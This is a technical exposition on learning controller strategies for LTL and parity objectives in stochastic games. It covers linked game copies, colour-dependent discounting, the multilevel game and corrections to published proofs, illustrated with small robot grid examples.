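However, the longer the robot takes to get round its loop, the smaller ε has to be. The table gives the returns at ε = 0.01 for loops without random moves. The loops in the middle column visit B once and are otherwise neutral, and those in the right-hand column visit C once and are otherwise in B. Play starts in B, immediately after the visit to C if there is one.

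| Steps in the loop | One visit to B, the rest neutral (pair satisfied) | One visit to C, the rest in B (pair violated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At 100 steps, a robot that always succeeds gets about the same return as one that always fails. Reducing ε to 0.001 separates the returns again, to about 0.91 and 0.09.

Because there are only finitely many pure memoryless strategies, every controller strategy with the best worst-case return also has the best worst-case satisfaction probability when γ is above a certain threshold. Bozkurt and colleagues conclude that minimax-Q finds such a strategy when γ is above this threshold. They prove that the threshold exists but do not say how to calculate it.

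### Why several pairs are harder

With more than one pair, the controller still needs no memory, but the adversary may need finite memory. Suppose we interleave two plays and the result satisfies pair i. Then both plays visit Cᵢ only finitely often, and at least one visits Bᵢ infinitely often. That play satisfies the pair by itself. Rabin conditions are therefore submixing, and the controller has a pure memoryless optimal strategy in every finite game. Chatterjee and Henzinger list both players' memory requirements in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*.

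The adversary has to make every pair fail, which may require alternating between actions, as it did at the robot's charger. Horn (2007) shows in *Dicing on the Streett* how much memory this can take. In each round of his game, the controller names two of the k pairs, the adversary must visit the good set of one of them, and the controller must then visit the bad set of either one. The adversary can win by keeping the pairs in an ordered list. It always picks the named pair nearer the front, and whenever the controller visits a pair's bad set, the adversary moves that pair to the front. If the controller visits the bad set of the pair that was not picked, that pair moves ahead of the picked one. A pair can fall back only k − 1 times before it reaches the end of the list, where the adversary never picks it, so the controller cannot avoid a pair's bad set for ever while the adversary keeps picking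 that pair.

The list has k! possible orders, which is 120 for five pairs and 3,628,800 for ten, although the number of states grows only in proportion to k². Horn proves that the adversary needs at least k! modes, even if it randomises. With fewer, the controller can win with probability 1.

This rules out attaching rewards directly to the product game with k pairs, which would be the simplest extension of the reward scheme. In a discounted game, the adversary has a memoryless optimal strategy. If the returns approached the satisfaction probabilities for all memoryless strategies, the best worst-case return would therefore measure the controller's success only against memoryless adversaries. In Horn's game with two pairs, the controller can beat every memoryless adversary by always visiting the bad set of the pair that the adversary did not pick. The best worst-case return would tend to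 1, but an adversary with two modes reduces the satisfaction probability to 0.

### Linked copies of the game

Bozkurt and colleagues avoid the problem by making the controller choose one pair at a time. They build k copies of the product game, and in copy i only pair i counts. In any of its own states, the controller can use an extra action to switch to the same state in another copy. Each switch passes through a dummy state in the new game's bad set, so a controller that switches forever visits the bad set infinitely often and loses. It can switch any finite number of times, but to win it must eventually stay in one copy and satisfy that copy's pair.

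The linked game has only one pair, so the three-discount scheme applies to it. It is also fairly small, with k(n + c) states if the product game has n states and the controller owns c of them. The induced strategy in the original game stores the automaton's state and the index of the current copy.

To state the guarantee, let W be the set of states from which the controller can satisfy some fixed pair with probability 1 against every adversary. The pair may differ from one state in W to another. The strategy that is optimal in the linked game then has a worst-case satisfaction probability of at least

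max over μ of min over ν of Pr(play reaches W under μ and ν).

The controller in the linked game can maximise the worst-case probability of reaching W, switch to the copy for a pair that it can satisfy from there, and stay in that copy. An optimal strategy does at least as well. Any play that satisfies its pair in the linked game also satisfies the Rabin condition in the original game, where satisfying any one pair is enough. The argument assumes that the controller gets a move after the play enters W, because it cannot switch copies in the adversary's states.

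Bozkurt and colleagues also claim that the value of the linked game equals the probability of reaching W, but the value can be higher, even with a single pair. For example, the adversary may own a state in B where it can either stay for ever or enter a lottery that gives the controller certain success or certain failure with equal probability. Staying satisfies the pair, so the adversary does the most damage by entering the lottery, and the worst-case satisfaction probability is 0.5. But an adversary that only wants to keep the play out of W can stay, so the worst-case probability of reaching W is 0. The guarantee still holds, because it needs only the worst-case satisfaction probability to be at least the worst-case probability of reaching W, but it can greatly understate what the strategy achieves.

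### A game the controller always wins

A three-state game in the same paper shows a more serious loss. The adversary owns s₀ and chooses between α, which leads to s₁, and β, which leads to s₂. The controller owns s₁ and s₂, where its only action is to return to s₀. The game has no random moves, and the two pairs are as follows.

| Pair | Good set B | Bad set C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {s₁} | empty |
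| 2 | {s₂} | {s₁} |

The controller wins every play. If the adversary chooses α infinitely often, the play visits s₁ infinitely often and satisfies pair 1. Otherwise the adversary chooses only β from some point on, and the play satisfies pair 2.

Yet the controller cannot guarantee either pair alone. An adversary who always chooses β makes pair 1 fail, and one who always chooses α makes pair 2 fail. W is therefore empty, and the guarantee is 0. The value of the linked game is also 0, because the adversary can see which copy the controller is in and choose β in copy 1 and α in copy 2. A controller who keeps switching copies loses because of the dummy states.

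The low value does no harm in this game, because the controller has no real choice. It would do harm if the controller could also leave from s₁ or s₂ and enter a lottery in which it satisfies pair 1 for ever with probability 0.1 and otherwise fails. In the linked game, leaving would be worth 0.1 and staying would be worth 0. The learned strategy would therefore leave and succeed with probability 0.1, even though staying succeeds with certainty in the original game.

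The loss depends on how the automaton divides the winning plays among its accepting pairs. In the original three-state game, a single pair with B = {s₀} and an empty C also accepts every play, and with that pair the guarantee would be 1.

### Why an exact conversion is expensive

In general, a linked game that lost nothing would have to be much larger. Deciding whether the controller can win a Rabin game is NP-complete, even without random moves. As Horn explains, the problem is in NP because a memoryless winning strategy is a short proof that the controller wins, and it is at least as hard as every problem in NP because 3-SAT can be translated into Rabin games. There may be no short proof that the adversary wins, since its strategy may need k! modes.

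In a game with one pair, a memoryless strategy is a short proof for whichever player wins. If every Rabin game could be converted quickly and exactly into a one-pair game of moderate size, the adversary's wins would therefore have short proofs too. Every problem in NP would then have short proofs of its "no" answers, so NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore expect an exact conversion to need exponentially many states, and present the linked copies as a substitute that takes less computation.

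Exact conversions to parity games with more colours exist. *Streett Games on Finite Graphs* (Horn, 2005) describes one that turns a game with n states and k pairs into a parity game of size n·k²·k! with 2k colours. For five pairs, the parity game is 3,000 times the original size, compared with at most ten times for the linked copies.

Solving the Rabin game directly does not avoid the long running time. *Simple and tight complexity lower bounds for solving Rabin games* (Casares, Pilipczuk and colleagues, 2023) proves that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can do it in time 2^(o(k log k)) multiplied by a polynomial in n. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Since k! is 2 to a power of order k log k, any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in n must have at least a roughly factorial dependence on k. *Deciding regular games* (2024) gives a method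 without the factorial, but its running time is exponential in the number of states. Di Stasio and Vardi obtain a similar trade-off by storing the answers to repeated subproblems in Rabin's 1972 algorithm. They add that in practice people usually convert Rabin games to parity games and solve those.

Learning methods took the same approach. In his dissertation, Bozkurt describes the linked-copies method as approximate. He and his colleagues later developed parity rewards, which removed the restriction to one accepting pair. However, the parity automaton may need many more states than a Rabin automaton for the same formula.

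### Two studies on a small grid

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method on a robot in a 5 by 5 grid. The robot moves one cell north, south, east or west at a time. Obstacles block it, and absorbing cells trap it permanently. With ε = 0.01, the three discount factors were γ_C = 0.99, γ_B = 0.9999 and γ = 0.999999. Each learning episode began in a random state and ended after 1,000 steps.

In one study, the adversary sees the direction the controller chose for the robot and picks one of four responses. It can leave the move alone, divert the robot to the left with probability 0.1, divert it to the right with probability 0.1, or do both, which leaves a probability of 0.8 that the robot goes in the intended direction. The robot must keep visiting cells labelled b and cells labelled c. From some moment on, it must also stay within the cells labelled d or within those labelled e. The automaton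 for this task has two accepting pairs.

The top row has b and c cells side by side, in the areas labelled d. But each time the robot crosses between them, the adversary can push it out of the area with probability 0.1, so it will eventually leave. The area labelled e covers most of the grid below and has its own b and c cells. After about 128,000 episodes, the learned strategy moved the robot back and forth between those two cells, avoiding the top row and an unsafe cell in the middle. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, this strategy completes the task with probability 1 whatever the adversary does.

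The other study is a pursuit in which the adversary controls a second agent. The robot now slips sideways with fixed probabilities, 0.1 to each side, and the second agent moves in the same way. The task is the same as before, except that the two agents must never occupy the same cell. There are 25 × 25 = 625 combinations of positions, and the automaton's states and the linked copies multiply this number further.

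The pursuit grid has four safe zones, two at the top and two at the bottom. An agent that travels between top and bottom falls into a trap with probability at least 0.2. The robot should stay in its zone until the pursuer arrives, because the pursuer may fall into a trap on the way. The strategy that the controller learned in about 512,000 episodes follows this rule. When the robot is in the top-right zone and the pursuer is far away, the controller switches to the other pair's copy and the robot stays where it is. The robot does not stay in the bottom part of the grid when the pursuer is there.

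In these early demonstrations, Bozkurt and colleagues show the learned strategies and the learner's own estimates of their values. They do not report results from repeated runs, compare the estimates with exact worst-case probabilities, or test the strategies against an adversary trained separately to beat them. They also do not check that γ is above the threshold in either game. The step size fell only to 0.05, but the convergence theorem for minimax-Q requires it to tend to zero. With γ at 0.999999, even value iteration with a known model may need about 2.3 million rounds to guarantee a tenfold reduction in error.

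The studies also provide little evidence of how much the linked copies lose. In the disturbance study, the robot can satisfy the pair for the e area with certainty, so the guarantee is 1 and there is no loss. The pursuit study might have shown a loss, but the paper does not report the worst-case satisfaction probability of the learned strategy or of the best possible one.

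## Parity rewards: why the best worst-case return gives the best worst-case probability

The linked copies lose value because the controller must choose one accepting pair and the adversary can see that choice. A parity condition requires no such choice because its colours form a single ranking, and the largest colour that recurs infinitely often decides the outcome. Rewards can follow the same ranking. Every LTL formula has a deterministic parity automaton, so a reward scheme for parity conditions covers every LTL task. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, when one parameter is small enough, the strategy with the best worst-case return under their scheme also has the best worst-case satisfaction probability.

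### One power of ε for each colour

Suppose the product game has κ colours, numbered from 0 to κ − 1, and choose a number ε between 0 and 1. In a state of colour c,

- the discount factor is 1 − ε^(κ−c), and
- the reward is ε^(κ−c) if c is odd and 0 if c is even.

With three colours, the discount factors are 1 − ε for colour 2, 1 − ε² for colour 1 and 1 − ε³ for colour 0. This is the earlier scheme for a single accepting pair, where colour 2 marks the bad set, colour 1 marks the good set and colour 0 marks neutral states.

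If we again read discounting as random stopping, play stops with probability ε^(κ−c) at each visit to a state of colour c, and the expected return is the probability that it stops in a state of odd colour. A visit to one colour is 1/ε times as likely to stop play as a visit to the colour just below it. At ε = 0.01, one visit to colour 2 is about as likely to stop play as a hundred visits to colour 1.

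The charging robot shows why the colours need different discount factors. When the adversary alternates between its two actions, play goes round a cycle in which colours 1 and 2 take turns. Let play stop with probability a in colour 1 and b in colour 2. Starting from colour 1, the probability of stopping in colour 1 is

a / (a + b − ab).

The cycle is rejecting, so the return should tend to 0. If a and b are equal, it tends to 1/2. With a single discount factor, the return of the patrolling robot that reached its region at every second step also tended to 1/2, although that robot always succeeded. If b tends to 0 while a stays fixed, the limit is 1. The limit is 0 only if a becomes negligible compared with b. Setting a = ε² and b = ε achieves this and gives a return of ε/(1 + ε − ε²).

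Only the powers of ε matter here. Multiplying a state's stopping probability and reward by the same positive constant, which can differ between states, changes the returns for any given ε but not their limits.

### Earlier work on colour-dependent discounting

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar proposed discounting tasks of this kind in *Discounting the future in systems theory* (2003). They argued that engineers should discount the future as economists do, because a possible fault in the distant future matters less than one today. They defined discounted versions of the ω-regular properties, a class that includes everything LTL can express, and gave algorithms for checking them in games and in systems without an opponent.

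Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka then worked out the connection with parity conditions in a series of papers. They began with games without chance in *Deterministic priority mean-payoff games as limits of discounted games*, which they said was inspired by de Alfaro and colleagues. They added random moves in *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games*, where each priority (their word for a colour) has its own discount factor.

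Gimbert and Zielonka start that paper by asking what infinite games are for. Real systems have a finite life, so an infinite game is useful only as an approximation to finite ones. A game whose payoff is the long-run average reward approximates a long finite game whose payoff is the average reward over its steps. Parity conditions have no such finite counterpart in general, because no payoff computed from the first n states converges to 1 on every successful play and to 0 on every failed one. Gimbert and Zielonka show that parity games are instead limits of games that stop at random, where the stopping probabilities tend to 0 one after another, beginning with that of the least important colour.

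*Concurrent Stochastic Games with Stateful-discounted and Parity Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order of these limits matches the importance of the colours. In the robot's cycle, taking a to 0 before b gives the correct limit of 0, and the opposite order gives 1. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) traces this characterisation to the 2003 paper and to a 2005 paper by Gimbert and Zielonka.

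A learning algorithm, however, needs a number for every discount factor at once, which a sequence of limits does not provide. We can get these numbers by letting the factors approach 1 together but at different speeds. Gimbert and Zielonka analysed the resulting returns for a single player in *Limits of Multi-Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2007). In *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010), they extended the analysis to two players and showed that optimal strategies also carry over to the limit. They use discount factors of the form 1 − w(1 − t)^π, where w is a positive weight, π is the priority and t tends to 1. With w = 1, 1 − t = ε and π = κ − c, these are the discount factors above.

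Their result covers more than parity conditions. If the payment on stopping can be any number, the return tends to a weighted average of the payments in the states with the most important recurring priority. A parity condition is the special case in which those states all pay 1 or all pay 0. If every state has the same priority and weight, the limit is the ordinary long-run average, which is why a single discount factor gave 1/2. Bozkurt and colleagues applied this kind of discounting to learning from LTL formulas in games with unknown transition probabilities.

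### Why the returns tend to the satisfaction probabilities

Returns always lie between 0 and 1. No reward is negative, and none exceeds 1 minus the state's discount factor. If every state paid that full amount, the first two rewards would add up to

(1 − γ₀) + γ₀(1 − γ₁) = 1 − γ₀γ₁,

and the first n would add up to 1 minus the product of the first n discount factors. No discount factor is larger than 1 − ε^κ, so the product tends to 0 and the total tends to 1. In terms of stopping, play stops with probability 1, and the controller receives 1 if it stops in an odd colour.

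Once each player fixes a memoryless strategy, the product game becomes a Markov chain. Let k be the largest colour in one of its recurrent classes, let s* be a state of colour k in that class, and let r = ε^(κ−k) be the probability of stopping at each visit to s*. Play within the class divides into rounds that each begin with a visit to s*. Let n be the average number of steps spent in other states during a round.

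Suppose first that k is odd, so that the class is accepting. In each round, play stops at s* with probability r, which is good for the controller. It can also stop in an even-coloured state, but the even colours in the class are at most k − 1, so each visit to one stops play with probability at most εr. The probability of a bad stop in a round is therefore at most (1 − r)nεr. Each round starts from the same state with the same probabilities, so what matters is how likely a good stop is compared with a bad one. The return from s* is at least

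r / (r + (1 − r)nεr) = 1 / (1 + nε(1 − r)),

which tends to 1 as ε tends to 0.

If k is even, the class is rejecting, and the same calculation bounds the probability of stopping in an even colour. The return from s* is then at most 1 − 1/(1 + nε(1 − r)), which is less than nε and tends to 0.

Play may start elsewhere in the class and take n′ steps on average to reach s*. Each visit to a state stops play with probability at most ε, so the chance of stopping on the way is at most n′ε, and the return differs from the return at s* by at most that amount. The time before play enters a recurrent class also has little effect on the return, because if it takes m steps on average, the chance of stopping first is at most mε.

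Together, these bounds imply that the expected return differs from the probability of entering an accepting class by at most (m + n + n′)ε, where n and n′ are the largest such averages for any class. The averages depend on the game and the two strategies but not on ε, so the return tends to the satisfaction probability as ε tends to 0.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove the limit by a similar comparison, replacing the colours of the other states with the most or least favourable ones. Three of their printed bounds need correcting, but the theorem is right.

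- The lower bound for accepting classes appears as 1/(1 − nε(1 − r)), with a minus sign in the denominator. That number is greater than 1, but returns are at most 1. The sign should be a plus.
- The upper bound for other states in a rejecting class contains the term (1 − εr)^n′. This tends to 1, so the bound cannot show that the return tends to 0. The term should be 1 − (1 − εr)^n′.
- The upper bound for plays on their way to a rejecting class multiplies the return in the class by a similar power. If the return in the class is 0, the printed bound leaves no room for the reward from an odd-coloured state on the way there. It should add 1 − (1 − ε)^m to the return in the class, where m is now the average time that such plays take to get there.

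### The charging robot's returns

The robot's automaton has κ = 3 colours, so a state of colour 1 pays ε². The adversary's two choices come at ⟨charger (on), qW⟩ and ⟨charger (on), qC⟩. Suppose that it alternates, turning the robot off in qW and moving it in qC. Both states then have the same return x, because from each of them play passes through one state of colour 2 and reaches the other:

x = ε² + (1 − ε²)(1 − ε)x, and so x = ε/(1 + ε − ε²).

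We can confirm from the Bellman equations that alternating is the most damaging strategy. In qW, turning the robot off leads to a state with value (1 − ε)x, and moving it leads to one with value (1 − ε³)x, because the workspace has colour 0 there. In qC, moving the robot leads to a state with value (1 − ε)x, and turning it off leads to one with value ε² + (1 − ε²)x. The alternating adversary chooses the action with the lower value in both states, so x is the worst-case value at the charger for every ε.

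At the entrance, which has colour 2, both of the controller's actions lead to the charger with probability 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, going up leaves the robot stuck at the charger. The automaton is still in qW when the robot arrives, so the first step there has colour 2 and all later ones have colour 1, which makes the stuck state worth 1 − ε. Going down instead leaves the robot at the entrance for another try, also with probability 0.1. This gives the following worst-case returns.

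| ε | From the charger | Go up | Go down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.155 | 0.082 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.107 | 0.0098 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.1007 | 0.0010 |
| limit | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The limits are the worst-case satisfaction probabilities, 0.1 for going up and 0 for going down. At ε = 0.1, the return for going up is more than 1.5 times the probability. It is still higher than the return for going down, as it is for every ε in this game. A return from the entrance is always below 1 − ε, because the first step gives no reward and has discount factor 1 − ε, so being stuck always gives a higher return than another try.

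### Why the limits are not enough

Other games leave less room for error. One example is the earlier game in which a robot can either keep patrolling its region or go through a door. Going through the door gives it a 0.6 chance of staying in the region for ever. The robot's task needs only two colours. Suppose the robot starts in the region and its patrol takes it through the region once every 20 steps.

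| ε | Keep patrolling | Go through the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.390 | 0.640 |
| 0.01 | 0.842 | 0.604 |
| limit | 1 | 0.6 |

Both returns tend to the right probabilities, but the patrol's return does so more slowly. At ε = 0.1, a learner that maximises the return would go through the door.

P(μ, ν) denotes the satisfaction probability under a controller strategy μ and an adversary strategy ν, and v(μ, ν) denotes the expected return at a given ε. By the limit theorem, v(μ, ν) is close to P(μ, ν) once ε is small enough, but how small may depend on the pair of strategies. The learner fixes ε before it looks for the best strategy, so the theorem alone does not rule out that, for every ε, the search ends at a strategy whose return is still far from its satisfaction probability.

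With infinitely many strategies to choose from, returns really can stay far from probabilities however small ε is. Take a game with three colours in which the controller, in a state of colour 1, can either stay there or make a detour through a state of colour 2. If it makes the detour with any fixed probability p > 0 at each visit, colour 2 recurs with probability 1 and the satisfaction probability is 0. The return is

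ε / (ε + p(1 − ε²)).

As ε tends to 0, this tends to 0 for any fixed p, but to 1 if p = ε². At ε = 0.01, a controller who makes the detour once in ten thousand visits earns about 0.990 but is certain to fail.

The best strategy in this game is to stay, which earns 1 and is certain to satisfy the formula. However, a nearly optimal strategy may fail, because a randomised strategy can come within 1% of the best return and still never satisfy the formula. For the same reason, a controller should stop exploring once it has finished learning, since even occasional random actions may make it fail the task. Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm explores at random during learning, but at the end it takes the action with the best estimated value in each state, which gives a pure strategy.

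### The smallest gap

Pure memoryless strategies avoid the problem because a finite game has only finitely many of them. The argument takes four steps.

There are finitely many pairs of pure memoryless strategies and finitely many starting states, so P takes finitely many values. If P takes more than one value, let d be the smallest difference between two distinct values, so that any two of these satisfaction probabilities are either equal or at least d apart. If P takes only one value, every strategy is optimal and there is nothing to prove.

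By the limit theorem, each pair has a positive threshold such that its return differs from its satisfaction probability by less than d/2 whenever ε is below that threshold. There are finitely many pairs, so the smallest threshold is also positive. We can therefore choose ε below it, so that the bound holds for all pairs at once.

A higher probability now implies a higher return. If P(μ₁, ν₁) is greater than P(μ₂, ν₂), it is greater by at least d, and therefore

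v(μ₁, ν₁) > P(μ₁, ν₁) − d/2 ≥ P(μ₂, ν₂) + d/2 > v(μ₂, ν₂).

Let μ* be a pure memoryless controller strategy with the best worst-case return, and let ν* be the pure memoryless adversary strategy that minimises P(μ*, ν*). Suppose some other strategy μ had a higher worst-case satisfaction probability than μ*. Then P(μ, ν) would be greater than P(μ*, ν*) for every ν, so v(μ, ν) would also be greater than v(μ*, ν*) for every ν. The worst-case return of μ would therefore exceed v(μ*, ν*), which is at least the worst-case return of μ*. This contradicts the choice of μ*, so no such μ exists.

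The adversary strategy that minimises the expected return may not minimise the satisfaction probability, and the last step does not require it to.

In the robot game, the satisfaction probabilities from the entrance are 0, 0.1 and 1, so their smallest gap is 0.1. At ε = 0.01, every return from there is within 0.021 of its probability, well inside the required 0.05. At ε = 0.1, some returns are off by about 0.19 or more, but the two controller strategies are still ranked correctly, so the condition, though sufficient, is not necessary.

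A smaller ε also allows for errors in learning. If every return is within d/4 of its probability, any pure memoryless strategy whose worst-case return is less than d/2 below the best has the best worst-case satisfaction probability. Its worst-case probability is less than d below the best, and the only possible difference smaller than d is 0.

Bozkurt and colleagues give the finite-gap argument for the multilevel game, a version of the product game that uses the full set of colours only when needed. The argument works the same way here. They conclude that minimax-Q learns an optimal strategy when ε is small enough. Minimax-Q still converges with state-dependent discount factors because they are all at most 1 − ε^κ, which is less than 1. The proof does not give a threshold for ε. The smallest gap and the average times both depend on transition probabilities that the learner does not know.

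### Strategies with equal probabilities

Bozkurt and colleagues claim a stronger link between returns and probabilities than this. They write in their proof that one pair of strategies has a higher return than another "if and only if" it has a higher satisfaction probability. The "only if" part is false, because two pairs with the same probability can have different returns. The robot's returns at ε = 0.01 include two examples.

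| Controller at the entrance | Always turn off | Always move | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up: return | 0.9801 | 0.9802 | 0.1068 |
| Go up: probability | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Go down: return | 0.9790 | 0.9791 | 0.0098 |
| Go down: probability | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the adversary always turns the robot off, both controller actions succeed with certainty. Going down has a slightly lower return because the robot may have to spend more steps at the entrance, where each step reduces the remaining return by about 1%. The error doesn't affect the theorem, because the argument above uses only the fact that a higher probability implies a higher return. A higher return implies only that the probability is at least as high.

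A strategy with the best worst-case probability therefore need not have the best worst-case return. Gimbert and Zielonka illustrate this with a two-state game. In the colours used here, the controller owns a state of colour 2, where it can stay or move to the adversary's state of colour 1, and the adversary can always send play back. The controller fails the parity condition whatever it does, so both of its actions are optimal for that condition. But only moving gives the best return, because it collects a small reward each time play reaches colour 1, while staying earns nothing.

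Maximising the return thus chooses among strategies with equal satisfaction probabilities, often in a sensible way. Bozkurt and colleagues observe that discounting favours strategies that satisfy the formula quickly. The satisfaction probability is the same whether a robot starts its patrol at once or wanders for a thousand steps first. David Blackwell drew a similar distinction for long-run averages in 1962. A sequence of rewards that starts with many zeros and then stays at 1 for ever has the same average as one that is 1 from the beginning, but most people would prefer the latter.

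Blackwell also found that in one-player problems with a single discount factor, the same strategies remain optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Gimbert and Zielonka prove this for two players and colour-dependent discounting by a different route from the smallest gap. For a fixed pair of pure memoryless strategies, the return is a quotient of two polynomials in ε. When the robot goes up and the adversary alternates, for example, it is

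(1 − ε) [0.9ε/(1 + ε − ε²) + 0.1(1 − ε)].

The difference between two such quotients is either always zero or changes sign only finitely often. Since there are finitely many strategy pairs, their ranking by return stops changing once ε is small enough, even among pairs with equal probabilities. A pair that is optimal for one such ε is therefore optimal for all smaller ones. Neither player can improve the return by switching to another pure memoryless strategy, and letting ε tend to 0 shows that neither can improve the satisfaction probability this way either.

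This route gives a somewhat stronger result than the finite gap does. The set of return-maximising strategies is the same for every ε below the threshold, so reducing ε further cannot improve the strategy and may slow down learning.

### Adversaries with unlimited memory

The comparison so far covers only pure memoryless strategies in the product game, but a real adversary may remember the whole history, randomise, and know the controller's strategy in advance. For the discounted game, the Bellman equations already give a guarantee on the return against every such adversary. The satisfaction probability needs a separate argument because a guarantee on the return at a fixed ε is not the same as a guarantee on the probability.

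Once we fix the controller's strategy μ* in the product game, only the action chosen by μ* remains in each state the controller owns, and the game becomes a Markov decision process in which the adversary makes all the choices. Asadi and Chatterjee use the same reduction for games in which both players move at the same time. If the fixed strategy is randomised, the new transition probabilities are the averages of the original ones over the strategy's actions.

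In this one-player problem, the adversary tries to make the largest recurring colour even. As the discussion of memory showed, a single player with a parity condition always has a best strategy that is pure and memoryless. An adversary with unlimited memory therefore cannot make the satisfaction probability any lower than the worst pure memoryless adversary can, and the smallest-gap argument already covers that adversary.

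As it stands, this argument works only if the fixed strategy is memoryless in the product game and the objective is a parity condition on that game's states. The adversary needed memory in the original five-state game because the charging robot's task is not a parity condition on those five states.

A controller with more memory cannot do better than μ* either, because the product game has a pure memoryless optimal controller strategy, and the worst-case probability of μ* is at least as high as that strategy's. Hence μ* achieves the worst-case value of the product game among all strategies for both players. Gimbert and Zielonka reach the same conclusion for their larger class of games by first proving that both players always have pure memoryless optimal strategies.

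For ε below the threshold, the strategy that μ* induces in the original game has the best worst-case satisfaction probability against all adversaries, including those whose memory grows without limit. This holds because every history-dependent adversary in the original game corresponds to one in the product game, with the same satisfaction probability. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore do not need to restrict their problem to adversaries with finite memory.

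## The multilevel game: a second layer of memory, tested on robots

Parity rewards lead to an optimal strategy once ε is small enough, but a small ε makes learning very slow if the automaton has many colours. With seven colours and ε = 0.01, a state of colour 0 has a discount factor of 1 − 10⁻¹⁴. Even with a known model, value iteration may then need about 230 trillion rounds to guarantee a tenfold reduction in error.

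Rounding such a factor up to 1 creates a different problem. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) study a related scheme with two discount factors and show that the Bellman equation may have several solutions if one of the factors equals 1, so a learner may settle on the wrong values. The rounding can happen by accident, because neural-network software normally uses single-precision arithmetic, which rounds 1 − 10⁻⁸ to exactly 1. Xuan and colleagues restore uniqueness by requiring the value to be 0 throughout every rejecting recurrent class, but a learner that does not know the game's transitions cannot identify those classes in advance.

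Bozkurt and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps all discount factors below 1. Their multilevel game starts with one colour and adds others only if the play keeps visiting them.

### One level for each number of colours

The multilevel game consists of κ copies of the product game, one for each level from 1 to κ. Level j distinguishes only the colours 0 to j − 1 and treats every larger colour as j − 1. Its rewards and discount factors are those of the parity scheme with j colours, so no discount factor at level j exceeds 1 − εʲ.

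Play begins at level 1. Whenever play leaves a state whose colour c is too large for the current level, the level rises to c + 1 with probability τ and otherwise stays the same. The level never falls. With five colours and ε = 0.01, the levels compare as follows.

| Level | Discount factor for colour 0 | Reward for colour 1 | Reward for colour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 − 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
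| 3 | 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| 4 | 1 − 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| 5 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

Level 5 is the plain parity scheme. A robot that succeeds by staying in a state of colour 1 earns a million times as much per step at level 2 as at level 5.

The lower levels sometimes reward the wrong plays. Level 2 treats colour 2 as colour 1 and pays for it, although a play fails if colour 2 is the largest that recurs. The mistake does not last, because each visit to colour 2 may raise play to level 3, where colour 2 earns nothing. But the rise has to come before the mistaken rewards add up. If we read discounting as random stopping again, a visit to a colour that is too large stops play with probability ε, and if play continues, the level rises with probability τ. For a play that visits only such colours, the probability of stopping before the level rises is

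ε / (ε + τ − ετ).

This probability tends to 0 only if ε/τ does, the condition Bozkurt and colleagues impose. At ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the values in their grid experiments, it is about 0.09. If τ equalled ε, it would be about a half, however small ε was. But a small τ keeps play longer at the low levels, where learning is fastest.

### Two layers of memory

A memoryless strategy in the multilevel game chooses an action based on the game state, the automaton state and the level. To play the same strategy in the product game, which has no levels, the controller must store the level as a mode. In the original game, it must also store the automaton state. The grid task below has four automaton states and five levels, so the controller needs up to 20 modes.

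The labels of the play determine the automaton state but not the level. Each time the controller leaves a state whose colour is too large for its current level, it makes its own random choice and raises the level with probability τ. The same sequence of states can therefore leave the controller in different modes. For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues allow random changes of mode in their definition of a finite-memory strategy, whereas the standard definition requires deterministic ones.

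The levels only make learning faster; the best strategy does not need them, because the product game already has a pure memoryless optimal strategy. After learning, the controller could in principle discard the coin and always use the actions learned at the top level. But the top level is the plain parity scheme, with the tiny rewards that the construction was meant to avoid.

### Does the optimum carry over?

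Bozkurt and colleagues state that, for all small enough positive ε, minimax-Q applied to the multilevel game learns a strategy that maximises the worst-case satisfaction probability in the original game. The conclusion is correct, but one step of their proof needs a different argument.

The first step is to show that returns approach satisfaction probabilities when both players use pure memoryless strategies in the multilevel game. Levels never fall, so each recurrent class lies within a single level. The class cannot contain a colour too large for that level, because play would eventually rise to a higher level and leave the class. The level therefore distinguishes all the colours in the class, and the return there tends to 1 or 0, as it does under the plain scheme. Play may take longer to reach a class than before, but the average time grows only in proportion to 1/τ. Play stops at each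 step with probability at most ε, so the probability that it stops before reaching a class is at most a constant times ε/τ, which tends to 0.

The finite-gap argument then compares the errors in the returns with d, the smallest difference between two satisfaction probabilities. d is fixed in the product game, but it may not be in the multilevel game, because there the satisfaction probabilities can depend on τ, which changes with ε.

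Suppose play starts at level 1 in a state of colour 1, then reaches a state where the controller chooses between certain success and certain failure. Play rises to level 2 before that choice with probability τ. A strategy that chooses success at level 1 and failure at level 2 therefore succeeds with probability 1 − τ, which is τ less than a strategy that chooses success at every level. This difference shrinks along with ε. If a strategy chooses failure only after two such rises, the difference can be τ², which equals ε when τ = √ε, as in the experiments. The errors in the returns can be at least as large as the difference, so making ε smaller does not necessarily bring them below d/2.

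The first part of the proof still shows that the strategy with the best worst-case return is nearly optimal for small ε, though not that it is optimal. There are finitely many pairs of pure memoryless strategies, so for every pair the return is within the same δ of the satisfaction probability, and δ tends to 0 as ε does. The strategy's worst-case satisfaction probability is therefore at most 2δ below the best achievable.

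We can prove optimality without using a gap. Let V(s) be the worst-case satisfaction probability from a product state s. V(s) is the same at every level, and the best worst-case return from s tends to V(s) as ε tends to 0. Consider the strategy that takes a return-maximising action in every state and at every level.

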